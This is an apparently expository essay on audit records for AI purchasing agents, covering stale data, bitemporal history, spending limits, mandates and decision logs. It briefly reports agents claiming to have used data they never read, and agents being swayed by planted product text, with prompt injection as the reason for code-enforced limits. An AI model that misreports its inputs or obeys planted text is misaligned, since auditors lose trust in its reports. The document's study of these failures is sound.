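The record also has to cover the whole run. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoAgent* that a value an agent has read stays in its context and keeps shaping later steps, even after the source has changed. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) built a server that logs every read an agent makes through it. The reads logged within a single step covered only 26.1% of the data the agents referred to in that step. The combined reads from the session covered 99.8% of the data the agents reported using, but the agents also claimed to have used data they had not. An AI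 judge put this over-claiming at 32%, and a human annotator put it at 49%.

Even a complete read set, the list of data the agent read, shows only what the agent had available. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data that influenced a decision from data that support it, and a read set alone cannot establish which data did either.

### Three ways to capture it

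The simplest method is to store a full copy of the read set. The harness sends each query, stores the response before passing it to the model, and adds the time and the source's version. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that works this way. For each tool call it stores the tool's name, the arguments, the returned value and any error, and for each model call it stores the messages, the settings and the response. An auditor can read such a record immediately. But this method stores the same data repeatedly, so if 10,000 decisions each read the same 5 MB price list, the copies take up 50 GB. A full copy also leaves out everything the agent did not read, so it shows 0 on order and omits the 02:08 purchase.

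With an append-only event log, the software records every change as an event at the end of the log and never alters earlier events. Fowler calls this approach event sourcing. To find a past state, the auditor's software starts from an empty state and applies the events in order up to the chosen time. Starting from a saved snapshot is quicker. If the midnight snapshot shows 470 units on hand and an event at 01:10 removes 50, the stock at 02:14 was 420.

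The reconstructed stock figure depends on where the auditor stops replaying the log. Suppose the 02:08 purchase is event 5,012 in the ERP system's log. Applying every event up to 02:14 gives 800 units on order, which matches the ERP system at that time, but the agent read 0 because its feed had processed events only up to 5,011. If the decision record includes that log position, the auditor can stop there and recover the 0. Bhadane and colleagues store a log position with every decision for this purpose.

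The guide *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?* from Akka, which sells event-log software, calls such a reconstruction "exact". It can be exact for changes in the log, but Fowler points out that the result also depends on answers from outside systems and on the code that processes the events, which changes over time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends labeling each snapshot with the last event it includes and the software and schema versions that can read it.

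Many ERP systems overwrite their rows and keep no such log. A company can add one through change data capture, which copies each row change as it happens. arc42's *event sourcing* notes that these copies lack business meaning. The log would show stock on order falling by 800, but not whether the goods arrived or someone cancelled the order. arc42 also describes a plain audit log as cheaper if a company needs its history only for compliance and never rebuilds a state from it.

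The remaining method stores only a reference to each document version in the decision record. The reference is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from data. In practice, any change to the data gives a different hash. The software saves each version once, under its hash. The auditor uses the hash to fetch the document, then recomputes the hash to check that it is the right one. With a 32-byte hash, the 10,000 decisions above need one 5 MB file and about 320 kB of references. *Springdrift* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's entire state, which it saves in Git, a version-control tool that identifies each saved version by a hash. An auditor can restore any past version or list the differences between two of them.

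A hash cannot be turned back into the data, so a company that deletes a price list also loses that part of every decision record that refers to it. References save little storage space for a stock level that changes every minute, since nearly every read would need a new stored version.

Hashes can also check an event log. The journal in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) stores a hash of the state before and after each step, and a separate program replays the log and compares the results. The check does not cover the configuration, separate text logs or the model's internal state.

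| Method | Storage | Time to answer an auditor | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the read set | High if many decisions read the same large files | Immediate | Everything the agent did not read |
| Event log | Grows with the number of changes, whatever the number of decisions | Slower, because software must rebuild the state | Outside data, and the agent's view if nobody saved the feed's position |
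| References by hash | Low for shared files that rarely change | One lookup for each reference | All content whose stored version the company deletes |

For the example order, the harness can copy the stock figures and quotes in full because they are only a few numbers, while references suit the contracts and price lists. The auditor also needs the ERP system's event log, which shows what the agent did not read, to discover that the data it used were stale.

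### When a fact was true and when the system recorded it

In *Temporal Patterns* (2005), Fowler uses a payroll to explain why a history needs two kinds of time. An employee earns $100 a day from 1 January, and the company runs its payroll on 25 February. On 15 March it learns that the rate rose to $211 on 15 February. On 4 April it learns that the rate from 15 February was actually $255.

The employee's rate for 25 February therefore has three answers, depending on when someone asks. Fowler calls the time at which a fact was true "actual time" and the time at which the system recorded it "record time". Database researchers call them valid time and transaction time, and a database that keeps both is bitemporal. It could store the payroll history like this:

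| Rate | True from | True until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 January | open | 1 January | 15 March |
| $100 | 1 January | 15 February | 15 March | open |
| $211 | 15 February | open | 15 March | 4 April |
| $255 | 15 February | open | 4 April | open |

A correction closes the "recorded" period of the old row and adds new rows, so no earlier value disappears. A query gives two times, *v* for when the fact was true and *r* for when the database held it, and returns the rows for which

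true from ≤ *v* < true until, and recorded from ≤ *r* < recorded until.

The answer is $100 when *v* and *r* are both 25 February, and $255 when *v* is 25 February and *r* is 5 April. An auditor needs the $255 to show that the company underpaid the employee, and the $100 to show that the payroll software correctly applied the rate it had.

A history with only one kind of time can't separate these findings because, as *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points out, it can't show whether the world changed after a decision or someone later corrected the data. *Temporal Requirements*, a chapter from a book on such databases, argues that only bitemporal data can meet a request to "keep history". Fowler is less strict, and writes that saving a detailed trace of the calculation is often a better way to explain an old bill than building a bitemporal database. A state snapshot is such a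 trace. It is enough to establish what the agent read but not what was true, so an auditor with only the snapshot can check the arithmetic but can't discover that an order was missing.

EPCIS, an existing GS1 standard, defines a common format for supply-chain events such as the arrival of a pallet, with fields for both when an event happened and when it was recorded. In Walmart's *EPCIS 2.0 Events*, a guide for companies that send it such data, a sample event happened at 08:30:00 and entered the repository at 08:31:05. The receiving system sets the recording time, so a sender can't backdate it. GS1's *EPC Information Services (EPCIS)* also defines a way to declare an earlier event wrong. In a sample from Walmart's *Error declaration*, a shipment recorded as leaving at 14:05 is declared at 16:20 never to have left. The declaration repeats the original event and adds its own time. An agent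 that counted on the shipment at 15:00 would have correctly followed its data, even though the shipment had not left.

Recording two times for each fact is not enough when an agent reads from a copy. *Semantics of Time-Varying*, a paper on temporal databases, observes that a fact gains another transaction time whenever another database receives it, and recommends keeping each one. For an audit, the relevant time is when the fact reached the copy the agent read.

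### The example order under three queries

The 02:08 purchase of 800 units became true at 02:08. Suppose the ERP system recorded it within the same minute. The feed received it at 02:20. The auditor can now ask for the inventory position at 02:14 in three ways:

| Query | On hand | On order | Inventory position | The rule's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was true at 02:14? | 420 | 800 | 1,220 | Order nothing |
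| What had the ERP system recorded by 02:14? | 420 | 800 | 1,220 | Order nothing |
| What had the feed received by 02:14? | 420 | 0 | 420 | Order 980 |

An auditor who checks only the actual inventory position would conclude that the agent broke its rule, because it ordered 980 units when that position was more than twice the reorder level. A bitemporal ERP database doesn't correct this mistake, because it recorded the purchase six minutes before the agent acted. Only the arrival time of the feed's data shows that the agent applied the rule correctly to stale data.

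The feed loses that time if it copies the ERP system's timestamp without adding its own. The row for the 800 units will then show only 02:08. An auditor who queries the feed a month later will find a purchase dated before the decision and may conclude that the agent ignored the purchase.

auditable-ai's *LIVE*, the documentation of a Python library for checking past decisions, turns this comparison into a procedure. The library tests an action against the current state. If the action fails, the library tests it again against the saved snapshot. An action that passes only on the snapshot relied on outdated data, while one that fails on both was wrong even on the data the agent had. The order for 980 units passes on the snapshot and fails on the true state. The procedure suits a check a few minutes after the order. In an audit months later, the "current" stock reflects months of sales and deliveries,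 so the auditor has to test against the true state at 02:14.

### Reads from several systems

Agents often collect their data from several systems, one after another. Suppose instead that the feed is up to date and the company has 420 units on hand and 300 more on order. The agent reads 420 on hand from the warehouse system at 02:14:00. A second later the warehouse books in the delivery, which raises stock on hand to 720 and lowers stock on order to 0. At 02:14:02 the agent reads 0 on order from the purchasing system. It calculates a position of 420, although the true position was 720 throughout, and orders 980 units that the rule did not call for. If it had read the two systems in the opposite order, it would have counted the delivery twice and calculated a position of 1,020.

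The two readings, 420 and 0, are the same as in the example order, but here both were current when the agent placed the order. An auditor could not tell the two cases apart from a snapshot with a single timestamp of 02:14, so each value needs its own time and source version.

Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) analyses this problem with two computers that pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records the sending computer before the token leaves and the connection afterwards, the combined record shows two tokens. If the observer records the connection before the token leaves and the computer afterwards, the record shows none. The record is consistent only if the computer had sent the same number of messages at the time of both recordings.

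Their solution does not need a shared clock. A computer records its own state and then sends a marker along every outgoing connection before it sends anything else. A computer that receives its first marker immediately records its own state, records that connection as empty, and sends markers in the same way. For each of its other incoming connections, it records the messages that arrive after it recorded its state and before the marker on that connection. The combined record is a state the system could have passed through, with every token counted once, though it may not match the system's actual state at any single instant.

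A company could use markers to take a consistent snapshot of transfers between its own warehouses, treating each lorry as a connection, but it can't make a carrier's quoting system send them. It should keep the snapshot the agent used, because the agent acted on those inconsistent figures, and store the consistent one beside it as evidence of what the agent should have read.

### Quotes, forecasts and memory

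Some data disappear altogether. An auditor can look up an official exchange rate for a past date, but not a carrier's quote that expired after 15 minutes. Fowler's remedy is to route every outside query through one piece of code, which saves each response and returns it in any later replay. For a quote, the harness should also save the request, since the price depends on the weight, route and date the agent asked about. It also has to save the quotes the agent turned down, such as supplier A's.

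Forecasts change without anyone having made an error. Suppose the forecast was 25 sales a day at 02:14 and 5 at 06:00. The first forecast justifies paying more for supplier B's faster delivery, but the same choice looks wasteful under the second. The record therefore needs to include the forecast as the agent received it, the days it covers and the time the model issued it.

An agent may also keep notes from earlier runs, such as "supplier A often delivers late". The memory store in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) gives each note both kinds of time. An update closes the old version and adds a new one, and a deletion only closes it, so an auditor can query what the memory held at 02:14. (Personal data in such notes may still require real deletion.)

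A preserved note can still be inaccurate. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance application in which software finds three separate exceptions to the guidelines and an agent summarises them as "one material issue". If only the summary survived, nobody could compare it with the facts, so the researchers store it as an assertion next to the three facts it describes. The note about supplier A would likewise need a link to the late deliveries it is based on.

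### Two agents acting on the same stock

Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live computing cluster. One found and repaired services with a faulty software image, while the other set up a test copy of one of those services. The second agent read the faulty image before the repair, and the first listed the services to repair before the test copy existed. Both reported success, but the test copy still had the faulty image. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this.

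The example order looks similar but has a different cause. The first agent placed its order six minutes before the second read the feed, so the two did not overlap. Running them one after the other would not have helped, because the second would still have read the late feed.

Version numbers let an auditor distinguish an old copy from a race. Suppose the ERP system numbers every change to an item's stock record, and the 02:08 purchase creates version 58. If the second agent's snapshot shows version 57 at 02:14, it read an old copy. In a race, both agents would have read version 57 before either ordered. Version numbers from one shared system also show which event came first when timestamps can't, for instance when two agents on different servers place orders within milliseconds of each other and the servers' clocks disagree by more than that.

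An old version number is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that the order was wrong. If the 02:08 order had been for 10 units, the true position would have been 430, and the rule would have called for 970 units instead of the 980 the agent bought. Zheng and colleagues measured the same problem in software that checks an action just before it takes effect. Blocking every action whose data had a new version stopped 80% of the actions that were still safe. Checking only the conditions that made the action safe blocked none of the safe actions, but it missed all five hazards that the stated conditions did not cover.

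Shared reservations can let agents see each other's pending orders even when a feed is late. MasuGate, a prototype from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), keeps pending operations, reservations and audit records in one database. If both purchasing agents had used such a database, the second could have found the 800 pending units at 02:14, and the auditor would have both orders in one sequence.

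Agents that only read can also pass on stale data. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent assessed the first version of a ticket and passed on its result before another agent rewrote the ticket. The software checked for outdated reads only when an agent wrote something, so it did not check the first agent's read. An agent that flags low stock for a buyer therefore needs its own state snapshot, even if it never places an order.

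## Recording what the agent was allowed to do

An auditor can tell from the saved stock figures why the replenishment agent ordered 980 units. To judge whether the agent was allowed to order them, the auditor also needs the constraints on the decision, with the wording and amounts that applied at 02:14.

### The constraints on an order

Most purchasing and logistics decisions have to meet several constraints at once, and each needs different data to check.

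| Constraint | Example of a rule | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Budget or spending limit | Spend at most $20,000 per supplier per day | Every order that counts towards the limit, with its amount and time |
| Approval threshold | A director approves contracts above $50,000 | The amount, the approver and the time of approval |
| Approved suppliers | Buy only from suppliers on the list | The supplier's identity and the list as it stood |
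| Contract price | Pay no more than the agreed price | The contract version, the unit price and any discounts |
| Sanctions screening | Do not buy from sanctioned parties | The supplier's name and owners, the list version and the result |
| Minimum stock | Keep at least 200 units | The stock and the expected demand |
| Delivery window | Deliver between 06:00 and 10:00 | The promised and actual times, with the time zone |

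Someone has to settle the details of such rules before software can check them. "Per day" needs a time zone, or the agent's code may count orders at 23:58 and 00:04 as the same day while the auditor's code counts them as two. For "per supplier", someone must also decide whether a subsidiary of supplier B counts as supplier B.

A spending limit can be misread if its unit is unclear. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an open protocol, begun by Google, for payments by software agents. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beneath the definition sets the maximum at 100.50. A program that read a $12,000 limit as 12,000 cents would stop every order above $120.

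### Hard limits and preferences

A hard limit rules options out, while a preference ranks the options that remain. Sanctions rules and spending limits are normally hard limits. Price and delivery speed are preferences, because a company will pay more for faster delivery or wait longer for a lower price. Minimum stock can be either. A hospital may treat its minimum stock of a drug as a hard limit, while a shop may let garden chairs fall below the minimum if restocking costs too much.

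An auditor can check whether the model followed a preference once the company puts a number on the trade-off. Suppose the company values each day of waiting at *w* dollars and wants the lowest total of price and waiting cost. Supplier A's total is 11,172 + 21*w* and supplier B's is 11,760 + 5*w*, so B's total is lower if *w* is more than $36.75. At $50 a day the model was right to choose B, and at $20 it should have chosen A. The decision record must therefore include the value of *w* that applied. If the company only told the model to "balance cost and speed", an auditor may think B was a poor choice but can't say that the model broke a rule.

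A limit that appears only in a language model's prompt is closer to a preference, whatever its wording, because the model may not follow it. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a model's input to change its behaviour, and it treats every language model as a potential attacker. Its checks must therefore run in deterministic code. For each limit, the auditor should find out whether code enforced it or it appeared only in the prompt.

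### The version in force

If the company cuts its per-order limit from $12,000 to $10,000 one month after the example order, an auditor who looks up the current limit will wrongly report the $11,760 order as a violation. Limits can also take effect retroactively, so their records need the same two kinds of time as the stock data.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a design by their company, ChainIT, that records each amendment, suspension or withdrawal of a grant of authority as a new entry linked to the old one, instead of editing the grant. An auditor can therefore establish what an agent was allowed to do at any past moment. The design also gives a version number to the set of rules the checking software applied.

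The version number is of little use without each check's inputs and result. An adequate entry for the example order might read "per-order limit, version 7, $11,760 against $12,000, passed at 02:14". Blackburn and colleagues argue against reducing all checks to a single "approved" flag. With only that flag, an auditor could not tell whether the sanctions check ran.

Sanctions checks need more detailed records than most because a supplier may be added to the list the morning after a check. Blackburn and colleagues would store the source, its version, when the software retrieved it, when it took effect, and whether a name matched. They also point out that an unlisted supplier may be exposed to US sanctions if a listed party owns it, directly or through other companies. The record therefore needs ownership data too. If someone dismissed a match as false, it also needs an explanation.

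Changing one constraint can loosen another. With a daily limit of $20,000 per supplier and five approved suppliers, the agents can spend $100,000 a day. Approving a sixth supplier raises this to $120,000, although nobody has changed the limit per supplier. To guard against this, Dakota, a payments vendor, requires anyone who adds a payee to an agent's mandate to make sure that the mandate also has a ceiling across all payees, on either the total amount or the number of payments, according to its documentation.

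### Blocked attempts, retries and overrides

A log of completed actions omits blocked attempts, so it can't show that a later action was a retry. In the earlier case, it would show the two $7,500 orders but not the rejected $15,000 order they replaced. Even a log meant to include rejections is ambiguous if it shows none, because rejections may have occurred without being recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that resolving this may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, though they regard the measurement problem as open. In purchasing, the harness could log when each limit check begins and ends. An order with neither marker either skipped the check or ran while logging was broken, and both are worth investigating.

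Recording every check does not have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report on their own group's tool, which intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the outcome. The tool added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a call to a language model takes seconds. It blocked all 48 of the researchers' prepared attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). A similar error rate on purchase orders could cause shortages, so auditors should sample blocked orders as well as completed ones.

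When a person overrides a check, the record should show who they were, what authority they had, what they saw and why they overrode it. An article on Mondaq about governing AI in supply chains advises companies to record human reviews and any decisions to override an AI recommendation. It warns that a retailer may face penalties over a supplier its AI system selected, even if no employee approved the choice.

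An order can change after a person approves it, so what that person saw matters. Blackburn and colleagues describe a case in which two people approve a payment file on a screen, but the company sends a different file. They propose computing a hash of the exact transaction, including the payee, amount and currency, and tying the approval to that hash. If someone approves 980 units and the agent then orders 1,080, the hashes differ and the approval no longer counts.

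### When the record cannot decide a policy

A policy is undecidable when the record lacks a field needed to tell whether the policy was kept. Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let π be a policy, *F* the set of fields needed to check it, and *S* the steps of the run that could supply those fields. If some field in *F* is missing from the record of every step in *S*, then

π(*L*) = ⊥,

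where *L* is the record and ⊥ means "undecidable". The proof is short. To decide the policy, an auditor has to find every field in *F* somewhere among the steps in *S*, and a field that no step recorded can't be found there.

The paper acknowledges that this result is not deep, since it follows almost directly from what it means for a field to be necessary. But in practice it means that logging more events doesn't make up for a missing field. A company could log a million orders in full detail except for the supplier's name, and still be unable to check a limit per supplier on any of them.

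In the example, the auditor can check the limit per order from the order's amount alone. The agent kept to this limit, since $11,760 is below $12,000. Checking the daily limit per supplier requires the amounts of all orders to supplier B that day. If the record contains only the $11,760, the auditor can't tell whether the company's other orders to B came to more than $8,240, which would have broken the daily limit. Nian and colleagues measure the share of policies that can be checked from a record, which here is one of two.

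The proposition is slightly too strict because it treats the set of necessary fields as fixed, when that set can depend on the values in the record. Under the daily limit alone, an order for $25,000 would be a violation whatever else the company bought, so the auditor could identify it without knowing the other amounts.

It also says nothing about whether the recorded values are true, and this matters more for the example order:

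| Evidence | Limit per order ($12,000) | Daily limit per supplier ($20,000) |
|---|---|---|
| The order's own amount | Kept | Undecidable |
| The order and the agent's feed, which showed no earlier order | Kept | Appears kept, at $11,760 |
| The order and the ERP system's full list for the day | Kept | Broken, at $21,360 |

The feed's data fills every field, so the policy appears to give a clear verdict, but that verdict is wrong. "Undecidable" would be more useful to an auditor because it would at least prompt a search for more evidence.

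### The agent's check and the company's limit

Suppose the replenishment agent did check the daily limit before it ordered. Its feed showed no other orders to supplier B, so it compared $11,760 with the $20,000 limit and the check passed. The code worked as intended, but the limit applies to the orders the company actually placed that day, which came to $21,360.

The auditor should report the passed check and the exceeded limit as separate findings. With only the first in the report, the control appears to work, and with only the second, readers may blame an agent whose code had no fault. Neither order can be singled out as the illegitimate one. The 02:14 order took the total over the limit only because it came later, and if the purchase of 800 units had come second, it would have done so instead.

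Blackburn and colleagues would prevent this by reserving part of the limit before each transaction, in a single step, so that two requests cannot reserve the same money. The 02:08 order would have reserved $9,600 and left $10,400, so the request for $11,760 would have failed. The agent might then have tried again with 866 units for $10,392. The limit would have allowed that order even though the company didn't need the stock, because a spending limit can cap the cost of a duplicate order but does not detect the duplication.

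Their design also lets a check return "stale/unknown" when its data are too old. This would have been the right result at 02:14, provided the feed reported how far behind it was.

### From a named person to an agent

An agent gets all its authority from someone with authority over purchasing, who grants it part of their own. The auditor has to be able to trace the order back to that person.

Many companies make this harder by letting agents log in as an employee, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls impersonation. The ERP system would show that a buyer placed the agent's orders at 02:08 and 02:14. Under delegation, the agent instead presents an access token, a digital pass that names both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says an outside party should be able to verify from such a grant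 that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action.

In the ChainIT design, the record of a grant includes its purpose, the permitted counterparties, the limits per transaction and in total, the period, the conditions for withdrawal, and whether the agent may pass its authority on. A separate record identifies the agent's software, the tools it may use and the person or role responsible for it. Blackburn and colleagues' software looks up the current status of the authority at each transaction, because they do not treat the grant as proof that the authority still exists. If the manager who authorised the replenishment agent left the company in August, an auditor would want to know who was responsible for it in October.

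Separate grants of spending authority can add up to more than the grantor's own limit. A manager who may spend $20,000 a day with supplier B could authorise two agents to spend up to $20,000 each. Each grant is within the manager's authority, but together they allow $40,000. The same can happen when an agent divides a task among sub-agents. A rule that nobody may grant more authority than they hold prevents this only if all the grants draw on one shared total.

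The log can also omit part of the chain. Nian and colleagues describe agent A handing a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task. Tokens don't fully solve this, because they establish who had permission at the moment of authorization but don't track the rest of the run. The same group's interception tool also records only the agent that made a call, not the full chain behind it. Recording the full chain requires a separate entry for each handover between agents, with the task, the authority passed on and an identifier that later steps repeat.

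### Signed mandates

A mandate is a digitally signed document that grants authority and that an outsider can check without access to the company's systems. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who wants an agent to buy unattended signs an "open" mandate that contains the limits and identifies the agent by its public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and presents both. The recipients check the purchase against the limits and return a receipt, even if they refuse the purchase. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set on a payment, including permitted payees, the amount, a total budget and repeated use.

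AP2 was designed for checkout payments, so a company that buys on credit would have to adapt it. Supplier B would then receive proof of the agent's authority with the order and could use that proof in a later dispute.

Mandates would not necessarily have kept the company within its daily limit, because AP2 counts spending against a budget separately for each mandate. If each agent had its own mandate with a budget of $20,000, the running totals would have been $9,600 and $11,760, and both purchases would have passed. Supplier B had both orders and could have spotted the breach if it had known the limit, but few companies want to tell a supplier how much they are willing to spend. AP2 partly avoids this conflict by splitting the mandate in two. The seller receives the part about the goods, and the budget goes to the organisations that handle the payment.

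BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a competing proposal from a banking-industry standards group, criticises AP2 for not recording which policy permitted a payment or who approved the mandate. It is right that a mandate with a $12,000 limit doesn't show which company policy set that amount. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign the mandate after obtaining the user's consent, in which case the signature proves only that the provider vouched for that consent. But the proposal, which uses mandate names from an earlier version of AP2, goes too far in concluding that "Dispute resolution has no evidence", because the current version's signed limits and receipts are evidence.

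The rules are still changing. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that it would develop agent-payment standards based on AP2 and a related Mastercard framework. AP2 does not currently cover delegation from one agent to another, so a company whose agents use sub-agents has to design that part of the record itself.

### When one agent requests, approves and receives

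Segregation of duties means that no single person can request a purchase, approve it and confirm that the goods arrived. It protects against mistakes as well as theft. Before paying an invoice, many companies compare it with the order and the warehouse's receipt. Suppose a company orders 980 units from supplier B, which ships 890 but sends an invoice for 980. A warehouse worker who counts the units will enter 890, and the company will dispute the invoice. An agent that handles the whole purchase might fill in the receipt from its own order. All three documents would then show 980, and the company would pay $1,080 for 90 units it never received.

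Splitting the work among three agents doesn't always restore the control. If an approving agent had reviewed the 02:14 order using the same late feed, it would have found nothing wrong. Two agents built on the same language model may also misread a contract in the same way, even if they have different names and access rights. An approval is independent only if the approver has different data or a different way of judging the data. Blackburn and colleagues require a person with independent authority to approve unusual transactions, such as a payment to a new payee.

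To test this, the auditor needs, for each of the three steps, the agent's identity, its configuration, its data source and the person responsible. A query can then list every order where two steps share one of these. The query should also cover the agent that assigned the work, since one coordinating agent may have created the other three. Agent payment protocols do not require this separation. AP2 defines five roles in a purchase but allows a single organisation to perform all of them.

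### Order splitting

An agent can also get around a per-order limit by splitting a purchase, as with the two $7,500 orders. An agent told to buy a fixed quantity may try smaller orders after a large one fails, without any intention of evading the rule.

Auditors usually look for split orders by totaling orders for the same item from the same supplier within a short period. A 24-hour period will miss an agent that waits 25 hours between orders, while a month will flag many ordinary repeat purchases. If the agent buys half the quantity from one supplier and half from another, only a total by item across all suppliers will reveal it. AP2 currently prevents one form of splitting by requiring a single checkout to contain everything on the user's list. According to its documentation, any future support for several checkouts would have to guard against duplicate orders.

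Some splits are legitimate, such as separate orders for two warehouses, and some apparent splits are accidents. In the example, two orders for the same item went to supplier B within six minutes, each below $12,000 and together well above it. The amounts alone would give an auditor good reason to suspect splitting, but the other records point to the late feed. Different agents placed the two orders, neither order followed a rejected attempt, and the replenishment agent's data showed nothing on order.

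## Recording how the decision was made

The replenishment agent's limits allowed it to buy from either supplier A or supplier B, so an auditor can't tell from the limits why it chose B. The auditor needs the decision logic, meaning the exact version and settings of the formula, solver, trained model or language model that turned the state into an action. The fields to store, and what an auditor can recompute from them, depend on the type of engine.

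### Stock formulas

A formula set the quantity in the example order, so a few numbers are enough to check it. The record must include the reorder level (600), the target (1,400), the inputs and the code version. At the recorded inventory position of 420, the formula gives 1,400 − 420 = 980 units, which matches the purchase order.

The code version matters because a rule's short description leaves out details. "Below 600" and "600 or below" give different results when the position is exactly 600. If supplier B sold only boxes of 50, the code would have to round 980 to 950 or 1,000, and perhaps nobody in purchasing would know which. An auditor who had the parameters but not the code could mistake the rounding for an error.

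The auditor may also want to know where the target of 1,400 came from. If a planner typed it in, a name and a date are enough. If another program recalculates the target every week from recent sales, that calculation needs its own record, because a target that is too high inflates every order based on it.

### Optimisation solvers

For a solver, the company should save the problem instance, which is the objective and constraints with their numbers, exactly as the solver received them. The ERP data alone isn't enough, because the program that builds instances from it changes over time. The record should also include the solver's version, its settings (including the random seed, the number of processor threads and the time limit), any earlier plan it started from, the plan it returned, why it stopped, and the optimality gap.

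When a solver minimises cost, it keeps track of the cheapest plan it has found and of a lower bound, a cost that it has proved no plan can beat. Solvers differ slightly in how they define the gap, but a common version is

gap = (cost of best plan found − lower bound) / cost of best plan found.

If the best plan found costs $10,000 and the lower bound is $9,800, the gap is 2%. The plan may already be the cheapest possible, and no other plan can save more than $200.

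Two correct runs of a solver can return different plans. Suppose two carriers each charge $800 per load and each has room for one of two loads. Giving the northern load to carrier X and the southern one to carrier Y costs $1,600, and so does the reverse. The solver returns whichever plan it finds first, which can depend on the seed, the solver version, the number of threads and the order of the constraints in the file. An auditor who reruns the problem and gets the other plan has not found a mistake. If carrier Y asks why it got the worse route, the answer is that the two plans were equal under the company's objective.

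Time limits make the answer depend on the speed of the computer. Suppose the limit is 60 seconds, and the company's server finds the $10,000 plan after 20 seconds but would need 70 to find one that costs $9,900. An auditor who reruns the solver on a faster machine might find the cheaper plan in 50 seconds and conclude that the agent wasted $100, although the solver did what the company had configured it to do. Some solvers can limit the amount of computation instead of the time, which removes this problem, and a company that expects audits would benefit from using that option.

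An auditor can check a solver's decision without reproducing the same plan. Adding up the stored plan's cost and checking the plan against each constraint takes moments, even if the search took an hour. A rerun can then test the stored gap. If the stored plan costs $10,000 and the gap is 2%, no valid plan should cost less than $9,800. Finding a plan 1% cheaper is consistent with that gap. If the rerun finds a plan 5% cheaper, at $9,500, either the stored bound or the stored instance must be wrong.

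### Trained models

A trained forecasting or ordering model has thousands or millions of parameters, called weights, whose values are set during training. The company has to store the weights themselves, because repeating the training run may not reproduce them. Each decision record can refer to the model version by its hash, so the company needs to store each version only once. If a model takes up 200 MB and the company retrains it every night, a year of versions needs 73 GB, however many forecasts the model makes.

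The record also needs the input features, which are the values the model received after other code prepared them. The same raw sales data can produce different values depending on that code. Suppose one feature is average daily sales over the past 28 days, and the shop sold 28 units a day but lost its data for seven of those days. The average is 21 if the code fills the missing days with zeros and 28 if it skips them.

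Most forecasting models return the same output for the same features, apart from tiny rounding differences between processors. Other models use random numbers. A forecasting model may simulate thousands of possible demand patterns, and an ordering model trained by trial and error in a simulation may draw its quantity at random from a range. To reproduce the output of these models, the auditor also needs the seed used to generate the random numbers.

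An auditor who has the model's weights, features, code and any random seed can recompute a forecast of 25 sales a day and confirm that the agent received it, but this doesn't explain why the model predicted 25. The company should save the whole forecast if it includes a range, since a stock rule may use the high end and ignore the average.

### Language-model agents

A language model works from its context, the entire text that the harness sends with each request. The context includes the company's standing instructions, the quotes, notes from earlier runs and the results of previous tool calls. The table lists what to store for each call.

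| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Full context, in its original order | The auditor can't tell which quotes, notes and messages the model had |
| Prompt, with its version | Nobody can tell whether the company had told the model to favour speed |
| Tool definitions | A tool called "get price" might return prices with or without tax |
| Exact model version | A general name such as "latest" may refer to another model next month |
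| Settings actually sent | Software between the agent and the provider may add defaults or drop settings |
| Tool arguments and results | A bad query looks the same as a bad answer |
| Raw output | Errors in the code that reads the output look like the model's choices |

The log should record the model version from both the request and the provider's response, because some systems switch to a substitute model when the usual one is overloaded. It should also keep the model's raw output, because the harness can misread it. Suppose the model writes "B rather than A" and the harness picks the last supplier named in the text. The order goes to A, and a log that contains only the harness's reading will wrongly show that the model chose A.

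A harness that logs the quotes as separate fields loses their order, which can affect the decision. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents built on 17 language models choose between two similar products in a simulated online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. They varied the prices, the ratings, which product the agent viewed first, and whether a page carried a line such as "This product is a best seller!" Among 30 people who made the same choices, viewing order shifted the results by 4 percentage points and the added lines by 9.9. For the agents, the largest effects exceeded 90 points. Models released since 2025 may be less easily swayed, but an auditor who knows both prices but not that B's quote came first, or that B's email described its stock as limited, may lack the detail that decided the choice.

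An auditor can use the stored fields to replay the harness and check that it turned the model's raw output into the right order, though rerunning the model may give a different output.

### Which engine set which part of the order

An auditor has to judge the quantity, which a formula calculated, separately from the supplier, which a language model chose. If the record attributes the whole example order to "a language model", the auditor may search the model's output for the cause of a surplus that came from an outdated figure in the formula's input.

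The harness should therefore log each value that passes from one engine to another. For the quantity, it should log the 980 the formula calculated, any quantity the model returned, and the quantity on the order. If all three are 980, the model didn't change the quantity. The sequence matters too, because here the formula ran before the model chose a supplier and so used the same target for a 5-day delivery as for a 21-day one. A company normally needs less stock when deliveries are fast, so running the formula after the choice might have produced a smaller order.

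Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, built an inventory agent with a clear boundary of this kind. A language model questions a manager about the business and fills in a table of parameters, each with a value, a unit and a status. Conventional algorithms then calculate the stock policy, and a language model explains it to the manager. In tests with simulated managers, this arrangement cost 32.1% less than letting GPT-4o make the decisions alone. Giving GPT-4o the exact parameters did not help, which suggests that its problem was the calculation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap may be smaller with current models.

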